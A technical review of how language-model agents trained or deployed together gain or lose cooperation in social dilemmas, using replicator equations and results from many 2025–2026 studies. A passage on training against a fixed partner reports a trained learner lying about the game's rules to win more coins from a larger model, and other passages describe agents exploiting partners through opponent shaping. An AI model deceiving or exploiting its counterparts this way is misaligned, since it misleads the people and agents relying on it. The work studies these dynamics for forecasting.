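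Weng and Lee attribute the collapse partly to missing information. Four cooperating neighbours can reflect settled cooperation at one stage of training and random exploration at another, but the network receives the same input in both cases. Adding both the current temperature and the stage of training to the input kept cooperation roughly steady as exploration increased. Adding the temperature alone helped at low and moderate exploration but reduced cooperation at high exploration.

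Old experience is a less likely cause. The network learned from a store of 90,000 past moves and outcomes. 900 agents fill that store in 100 steps, and training lasted 95,000 steps. If outdated experience were the main problem, larger stores should also have reduced cooperation, but they increased it when exploration was low.

The evidence against sharing a network is itself mixed. Weng and Lee divided the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, and looked for the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a threshold. With one network, this limit fell steadily as exploration increased. With ten, it fell at first and then partly recovered, but the threshold was only 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the single network. Splitting the network made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but also much less common to begin with.

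## Comparing the forecast with language models trained together

The equation for GRPO predicts that language models trained on their own rewards will stop cooperating in a social dilemma, unless their partners' responses make defection unprofitable. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several models this way. They did not make a replicator forecast, but the rules of their three games are simple enough to derive one from.

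### Three games

Each game lasted ten rounds. The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompts labeled the actions A and B and never named the game, so the models could not simply recall it from their training data.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each agent values each type of item at 1 or 10 per item, and both agents know all the values. Each agent states how many of each type it wants. If their combined requests for a type exceed ten, they receive shares in proportion to their requests.

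Trust-and-Split has ten coins and adds conversation. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message and then states how many coins it wants.

A cooperative agent leaves items to whoever values them more, and a greedy one asks for everything. The table gives the average reward per round, assuming honest messages.

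| Game | Both cooperative | Both greedy | Greedy agent, cooperative partner | Cooperative agent, greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

In the two sharing games, greed raises an agent's reward by a fixed amount, 14.2 in Split No-Comm and 2.5 in Trust-and-Split, whatever its partner does. Both are donation games with a constant added to every payoff, so the one-round equation predicts greed in all three games.

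### The drift to greedy play

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four to eight billion parameters. Each model played against its own latest version, and GRPO credited each player with its own rewards from the current and later rounds. Every family ended at the greedy reward level in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above that level and drifted down to it. (A high starting reward is only weak evidence of a cooperative disposition, since two agents that choose at random average 2.25.)

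The way GRPO forms its groups did not cause this result. Piche and colleagues compared each player's return with the same player's returns in other games that shared a random seed, which kept the push towards greed in Trust-and-Split at 2.5. Grouping the two players of one game would have raised it to 27.5.

The sharing games also penalized drifting from the starting model, but the equation suggests the penalty was far too weak to preserve cooperation. With rewards divided by 100 and a penalty weight of 0.001, the log odds of cooperating in Trust-and-Split would settle about 25 below their starting value.

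Greedy pairs in Trust-and-Split averaged 27.5 per round. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9, because cooperating raises the partner's reward by 25 and lowers the agent's own by only 2.5. But when these cooperators were paired with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. A cooperator that always claims the coins when it has the winning hand would average at least 25, so the trained cooperators must sometimes have claimed too little.

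The agents told each other their hands honestly and then both asked for every coin, which shows that they were greedy. Their reward of 27.5 is not enough to show this, because two agents that always ask for half the coins earn the same.

In the sharing games, the Qwen models earned more than the greedy level for a while before falling back to it, whereas the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to it. A two-action table cannot reproduce this temporary rise. One possible explanation comes from treating each hand in Trust-and-Split as a separate state. Against a partner that asks for ten coins, asking for ten instead of none gains 50 with the winning hand but only 5 with the losing one, so the training signal for asking for ten is ten times as strong with the winning hand. Two agents that begin by asking for five coins average 27.5. Their average rises to 35 once they ask for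 ten with the winning hand, then returns to 27.5 when they learn to ask for ten with the losing hand as well.

### Separately trained models

In self-play, one set of weights controls both players, so they do not learn independently in the strict sense. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) gave two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model, separate trainable weights. Each copy learned from its own reward using PPO, another policy-gradient method, and saw the moves of the previous round. All five pairs trained this way ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

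The results for Chicken support the two-agent equations over the one-population equation. In this game, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. In each of ten runs, one agent learned to swerve and the other to go straight, whereas the one-population equation predicts that each agent sometimes swerves and sometimes goes straight.

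The direction is harder to forecast in bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to play both buyer and seller in one-off negotiations, with each side rewarded for its own gain. Joint training mostly moved prices in the seller's favour, led to fewer deals and destroyed up to 14% of the available gains from trade. Although this resembles a collapse of cooperation, the argument from the Prisoner's Dilemma does not apply, because a failed deal leaves both sides with nothing and greed is therefore not always the better strategy.

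### When the collapse happens

None of these experiments tests a forecast of the time scale. Piche and colleagues used a learning rate of three millionths, but to predict how many training steps a collapse takes, a forecaster would also need the starting probability of each action and how much one update changes the log odds.

The delay also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. The language models were trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. This partly cancels the slowdown that plain policy gradient shows near full cooperation. By a rough calculation, if sampling noise dominates the gradients, making the initial defections ten times rarer lengthens the delay about threefold with Adam, compared with almost tenfold with plain policy gradient.

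To test the time scale in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an experimenter could record the probability of cooperating after every update. While cooperation is high, each rule predicts that a different quantity will fall at a steady rate:

- the log odds of cooperating, under the replicator equation
- one divided by the defection rate, under plain policy gradient
- one divided by the square root of the defection rate, under Adam with noisy gradients.

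The experimenter could find which of these fits the first part of a run, estimate the speed from it, and predict when cooperation will fall below one half.

### Why the models did not learn to reciprocate

The one-round equation predicts the right end state but leaves out reciprocity, which could have changed it. The models saw earlier moves, and training discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 or 0.96. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that starts defecting in the first of ten rounds against grim trigger gains 2 at once, then loses 2 in every later round, for a total loss of about 11 after discounting. Reciprocating would have earned more, yet no model trained this way ended up cooperating. Defection in a predictable last round is an unlikely cause, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they randomized the length of the games.

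The comparison lacks a measurement of how strongly the partner reacts to greed. An experimenter can force one greedy move in a copy of a game, record how much less likely the partner is to cooperate in each later round, then discount these drops and add them up. The greedy move loses more than it gains if the total exceeds 0.67 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.24 in Split No-Comm or 0.10 in Trust-and-Split. Each threshold is the gain from greed divided by the value of the partner's cooperation. Repeating the test during training would show whether the models never retaliated enough or retaliated enough at first and then stopped.

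In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) made a similar measurement in a repeated pricing game between two firms, where cooperation means keeping prices high at customers' expense. They copied running games, forced one firm to cut its price by 10%, and kept the same random seeds so that later differences would come from the cut. Agents based on Qwen3-0.6B and trained by GRPO in self-play settled near the competitive price and did not react to the cut. Agents trained to value only current profits behaved almost identically, so valuing the future was not enough to produce retaliation.

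Tran and Yu explain that a copy of an agent never cheats systematically, so self-play does not link the agent's price to its rival's. This may also be why the models in the three sharing and dilemma games failed to reciprocate, but nobody has run the forced-move test on them. The pricing agents also started differently, charging far more than a monopolist would before training and earning less than they would have at competitive prices. The fall in price therefore corrected a mistake rather than ending cooperation.

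### Learning that anticipates the partner

Advantage Alignment changes the training signal to take account of how the partner learns. An agent's advantage in a round is the amount by which its return beats a baseline. Ordinary policy gradient reinforces a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where Bₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round and β sets the weight of the added term.

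The method assumes that the more valuable an action is to the partner, the more often the partner takes it. When the agent helps the partner, it makes the partner's earlier moves more valuable, and so more likely in future games. This is worthwhile if those moves were good for the agent. If they were bad, the sum in brackets is negative, and the added term favours moves that lower the partner's return.

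The values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma were β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. As an example, cooperating might have an advantage of −0.1 for the agent and +0.3 for its partner. If past rounds went well and the sum in brackets is 1, cooperating scores −0.1 + 0.135 = 0.035, so training reinforces it. If the sum is −1, cooperating scores −0.235, and training discourages it more than ordinary policy gradient would. The trained agents played much like tit-for-tat.

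The replicator equation and its policy-gradient version no longer apply, because they contain only the agent's own payoffs. Here the direction of learning also depends on the partner's payoffs and on what happened in earlier rounds. Two agents with identical policies in the same game can move in opposite directions if they have different values of β. A forecaster would need a new equation that includes the added term.

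Each agent's training updates use its partner's advantages, so the agents are not independent learners either. Companies training competing agents would have to share that information. Once trained, an agent needs only its own observations.

Piche and colleagues tested the added term by setting β to zero and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. They ran each setting three times.

| Game | Average reward with the term | Average reward without it |
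|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.96 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 111.4 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 41.3 | 29.0 |

The method did not always work. In a larger set of eight runs per game, the models still became greedy in two runs of each sharing game, and one Prisoner's Dilemma run was unstable. In the poor runs, the probabilities computed while generating text gradually diverged from those computed during training, and the models' language deteriorated. Some of the failures may therefore be numerical rather than strategic. The method has produced cooperation only in Qwen-2.5 models. When the researchers tried Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down.

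An agent can also learn to influence its partner's training without seeing the partner's rewards. Garcia Segura and colleagues let one model, the shaper, see a running count of past outcomes and update only after its partner had updated five times. The shaper eventually earned 3.96 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its partner 0.10, although the partner would have earned 1 by defecting. The two-agent replicator equations cannot produce this outcome if both agents sometimes defect at the start, because the partner's log odds of cooperating can only fall.

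The same method can also produce cooperation. When the experimenters changed the shaper's rewards so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, every run ended with both agents cooperating, even though the partner's rewards were unchanged. In the Stag Hunt, nine of ten pairs without a shaper ended up hunting hare, while pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stag.

### Training against a fixed partner

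When one agent is frozen, the forecast is simpler because only the other agent learns. The learner should move towards the best response to the frozen policy. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent on Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. Over three runs, the learner began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps, and the gap in their rewards kept widening. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps.

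The learner sometimes lied about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A forecast based on a payoff table with only honest cooperation and honest greed would have been right about the direction of learning, but would have left out this tactic and the extra reward from it.

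In eight runs against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the learner came to cooperate instead, which also agrees with the forecast. A greedy request gains 2.5 on average, but a partner that retaliates can withhold cooperation worth 25. The retaliation was imperfect, since greedy agents earned 30.0 when paired with Advantage Alignment agents, which earned 26.2.

### Training that kept cooperation

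Shared rewards can sustain cooperation in larger groups. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, rewarded seven language-model agents for their team's total. In one game, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of eating. When each agent had its own trainable weights, the agents divided the work and collected about 93 apples per episode, but they collected almost none when they shared one set of weights. This does not contradict the forecast, because an agent gains nothing by leaving the work to others when all receive the same reward.

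Mao and Perrault also show why a forecast of cooperation has to be checked against the agents' behaviour, not just their reward. In a harvesting game, the agents became much better at preserving the apple patches, but their reward barely rose. In a cooking game, the reward rose even though one agent did all the work.

The strongest counterexample comes from small neural networks that each learned from their own reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents read the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, much as a language model reads its prompt. They played half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which. Across ten random seeds, agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method came to cooperate. When they trained only against each other,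 or were told who their partner was, they ended in mutual defection, so access to the game's history was not enough to produce cooperation.

Averaging payoffs over these partners would give a wrong forecast of defection, because a random strategy is, on average, as likely to cooperate after a defection as after cooperation. But an agent that can't tell in advance whom it faces has to infer its partner's strategy and adapt during the game. Weis and colleagues found that a new learner could exploit such an agent by making lopsided cooperation the agent's best response. When two of these exploiters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became cooperative.

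Training against varied partners may produce cooperation only if those partners are different kinds of agents. In the language-model runs without the Advantage Alignment term, agents played about half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and all still became greedy. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that small networks also kept cooperating when they learned to assign reputations, while ordinary PPO agents did not.

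The training partner also affected what the language models learned in the pricing game. In all three of Tran and Yu's runs against tit-for-tat, the agents learned to keep prices high but never learned to punish a price cut. Agents trained against a rival that cheated learned to match its cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of agent could earn the same high profits, but only those that matched cuts could make undercutting unprofitable. A 10% cut against them lost money in four of nine runs, and a cut of about 16% lost money in seven.

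In no run did the models learn the longer price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, even though it would have been profitable. They almost never tried it, and learning from sampled actions can only reinforce moves that an agent makes. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

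## Forecasting for deployed agents whose weights are fixed

For deployed agents whose weights are fixed, the replicator equation again describes a population, whose mix of agents changes as users or operators replace less successful agents with copies of more successful ones. A type is whatever an operator copies, such as the weights, system prompt and tools.

Copying prompts can change how a population of agents behaves even when their weights are fixed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of twenty agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The agents earned money by answering arithmetic questions, and altered copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents. When wrong answers cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When output cost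 money and errors were free, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because shorter answers were cheaper but usually wrong. In a social dilemma, copying agents that are cheap to run could similarly eliminate cooperation as a side effect.

The replicator equation assumes that agents meet at random, that the payoffs between any two types stay the same, and that types spread through copying in proportion to their payoff advantage. It also treats the population as very large and cannot introduce a type that no agent already uses. Agents in different roles, such as buyers and sellers, need separate equations. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) uses separate equations for institutions and their users, with a parameter for how much faster the institutions adapt.

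### Tit-for-tat against always defect

Suppose every agent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and each match lasts ten rounds with the main payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. A tit-for-tat agent facing a defector earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
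| Tit-for-tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect earns | 14 | 10 |

If p is the share of tit-for-tat agents, they earn 9 + 21p on average and defectors earn 10 + 4p. The replicator equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(17p − 1).

Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if its share is above 1/17 (about 6%) and dies out if its share is lower. Replicator dynamics using the one-round table would have predicted defection from any mixed start.

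For matches of n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is about 33% for three rounds and 0.5% for a hundred. With two rounds or fewer, tit-for-tat never spreads. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the general condition for both types to be stable: n must exceed (T − P)/(R − P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, n must exceed 4/2, or 2.

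Tit-for-tat needs a larger share of a small population, because an agent doesn't play against itself. In a population of N agents, tit-for-tat has the higher average payoff only if more than (N + 20)/17 agents play it. In a population of 20, that means at least three agents, or 15%. Chance can also move a small population across the threshold in either direction.

### When the assumptions are doubtful

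The assumption of random matching fails if a platform lets agents choose partners or pairs customers of the same provider. Suppose each agent in the example plays a fraction a of its matches against its own type and the rest at random. When tit-for-tat agents are very rare, they earn 9 + 21a, while defectors earn 10. If a is above 1/21, or about 5%, tit-for-tat spreads from any starting share.

The way a tournament is organised can also change how the agents play. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six copies of a model play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. Phi-4 cooperated in 21% of rounds when everyone played everyone for an individual score, 13% when two teams played only each other for a team score, and 43% when agents played both teammates and rivals for both individual and team scores. The stated goals changed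 along with the matching, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Either way, a payoff table measured in one tournament would have been wrong for another.

Payoffs also change when a provider updates a model or when groups grow. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or collective. In a public goods game, the simulation doubled the group's contributions and split them equally among all members. An agent that contributed one unit therefore lost a net 0.5 units in a group of 4, but 0.97 in a group of 64. Across this game and two other dilemmas, users in larger groups mostly ended up choosing selfish instructions, and total payoffs were low.

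Each of those users compared payoffs with a random peer and sometimes copied the peer's model and instruction. The probability of copying rose with the peer's payoff advantage along an S-shaped curve, not in exact proportion to success. With only two types in a large population, any rule that favours the type with the higher payoff gives the same threshold, though not the same speed. With three or more, the end state can depend on the rule. The assumption that users copy more successful peers is weakest when users choose by price or habit, can't see how well other agents do, or get a new model because their provider switches everyone at once. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to where such a population would settle, not how soon it would do so.

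A forecast can also fail because it omits a type of agent. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how agents that always cooperate can drift into a tit-for-tat population, since the two types earn the same while there are no defectors. In the ten-round example, a defector earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Once tit-for-tat's share falls below 5/9, or about 56%, a rare defector earns more than the 30 that everyone else earns, and defection spreads. An operator who replaces a retaliating agent with a more trusting one would see no loss until defection spreads.

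New types need not appear at random. As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market in which they removed and copied agents regardless of success. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that the rewriting step may itself favour longer, more accurate answers. A forecaster who sees a type spread needs this kind of control before attributing the spread to the type's payoffs.

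### Measured payoffs in open-source games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, applied the replicator equation to payoffs measured between language-model agents. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing its moves. All the agents used the model Kimi-K2, and their instructions defined three types:

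- payoff maximisers, told only to maximise and defend their score
- cooperative maximisers, told to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception
- deceptive maximisers, told that they could mislead the opponent, including through their code.

Pairs of agents wrote programs to play ten-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the main payoffs. Each pair played ten matches, seeing the results and rewriting their programs between matches. They also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for each coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

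The two games gave different forecasts. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every mixed start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the initial shares. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better there because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. (Their printed equation lacks a pair of brackets, without which the shares would not keep summing to one.)

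These forecasts predict the mix of instructions in the population, not the agents' moves. A payoff maximiser may cooperate when that raises its payoff, so its success in the Coin Game does not show how often the final population would cooperate. To predict that, the forecaster also has to measure how each surviving type plays against itself. The assumption of stable payoffs is also doubtful, because the agents kept revising their programs. In the Coin Game the programs grew more complex over most of the ten matches, and a longer series might have produced a different payoff table.

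### When the scale of the payoffs changes

Rescaling all payoffs does not change the outcome the replicator equation predicts. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rescaling also leaves language models' choices unchanged. Five commercial models each played copies of themselves in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs described as penalties. The experiment covered 10,000 matches, five languages, and ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original penalties.

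| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

As the penalties grew from tiny to large, Grok went from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. The effect of instructions also changed with the size of the penalties. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

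Han and colleagues compared the models with a simulated population of 100 players that copied one another's strategies. The scale of the payoffs does matter here, because players copy by the same S-shaped rule that Willis and colleagues used. With the setting used in the main comparison, a player has a 60% chance of copying someone who earns 4 points more. If all payoffs were ten times larger, that chance would be 98%. Larger payoffs therefore strengthen selection, which in this population favoured always defecting.

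As the scale rose, always defecting spread through the simulated population until it had almost taken over. Across the five language models combined, however, play that resembled always defecting became less common, mainly because of GPT and Grok. At scales of 0.25 and above, such play made up 26–31% of the models' play, while always defecting made up 45–100% of the simulated population.

This does not refute the evolutionary forecast, because no agent in the language-model experiment copied a more successful one. Han and colleagues treat the gap as descriptive, since the forecast models selection among strategies while the experiment shows how fixed models respond to different prompts. But a payoff table measured with penalties of 2 and 6 may be wrong for the same models when the prompt gives penalties of 0.02 and 0.06.

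The experiment also gives a reason not to assume that a model plays tit-for-tat. For each of the five models, choices depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. About 95% of the games that the classifier labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly match any of its four standard strategies. A forecaster should therefore replace the worked example's scores of 30, 9, 14 and 10 with measured ones.

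### Change within a conversation

A model with fixed weights can also stop cooperating partway through a game, because its input includes the earlier moves. Neither use of the replicator equation describes this change, although a graph of it may look the same as a graph of cooperation falling during training.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of the visible history affects cooperation. Copies of seven models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and each prompt showed the most recent 0 to 80 rounds. The prompts said that another round was very likely and asked the models to maximise long-term reward. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew beyond a few rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two visible rounds, 36% with five and 21% with eighty.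 Five of the other models stayed at or very near 100% at all three lengths.

Three further tests point to the content of the history and how models reason about it:

- In the Trust Game, replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation substantially restored cooperation in all five models tested. The prompt still showed 80 rounds, so length alone did not cause the decline.
- When an agent that saw 80 rounds played one that saw two, the agent with the longer history cooperated less. For Llama-4-Scout the gap was 28 percentage points.
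- Cooperation usually fell less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it.

Training affects how strongly a model reacts to past rounds. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model families at three stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. The middle column below averages the six games with two actions, and the last column gives the range over four levels of benefit in a three-player donation game.

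| Training stage | Change in cooperation from 2 to 40 visible rounds | Cooperation in the donation game with 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 53–54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 points | 13–16% |
| Preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 9–12% |

The base models' donation rate is weak evidence of a cooperative disposition, because it barely changed with the benefit of donating and was close to what random choice would give. The evidence on history is stronger, since cooperation fell in all seven families at both later stages. Most of the extra decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the further difference of 2.8 points could be due to chance.

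Different checkpoints create different histories in self-play, so the researchers also showed models the same saved records from a public goods game. When the prompt described another round as very likely, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 after the later training. When the prompt said the round was the last, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. Reciprocity aimed at future rewards cannot explain these last-round reductions, because withholding earns more in a last round whatever happened before.

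Models that reason at length before answering can also behave differently over time. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent chose either an institution whose members could reward and punish one another or one without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each institution's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members.

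| Model | Average contribution | Share of free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The averages do not show how contributions changed over time. The four conventional models tested moved towards high contributions, while o1-mini's contributions fell to zero. The low- and medium-effort versions of o3-mini stayed near a fixed amount. Contributions from o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung up and down, but these two models had only one run each, compared with five for the others.

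These reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they differ from the conventional models in other ways besides reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the free-riding. *The Memory Curse* provides better evidence because it tested the same model with written reasoning on and off. But o1-mini's decline shows that cooperation can collapse within 15 rounds even when no agents are trained or replaced.

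### Finding out what changed

If cooperation falls in a deployed system, the forecaster has to find out whether the weights, the context or the mix of agents changed. This requires saved model versions, complete input logs and a record of how many agents of each type were active.

| Possible cause | Test | How to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Give the earlier and current versions the same saved inputs many times | Use a learning equation if training continues; treat a one-off update as a new type |
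| Context | Restart the current version with its original prompt and no history or stored notes | Measure cooperation by round and history length |
| Mix of agents | Test each type against the same fixed partners, then compare its earlier and current shares | Use the replicator equation over types |

The fixed partners matter because a type's cooperation rate can fall when only the population mix has changed. In the ten-round example, tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds with its own type and in one round with a defector. If half the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, the tit-for-tat agents cooperate in 55% of their rounds. If their share drops to 20%, they cooperate in 28%, although their rule is the same. An operator who looked only at the logs might conclude that an update had made the agents less cooperative.

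Causes can also combine. For example, an update may leave first-round behaviour unchanged but make the model react more strongly to past defections. The forecaster can detect this by running the old and new versions on the same saved histories, both short and long. If the versions differ only on the long histories, the update changed how the model responds to context, and a payoff table measured in short matches will not show the change.
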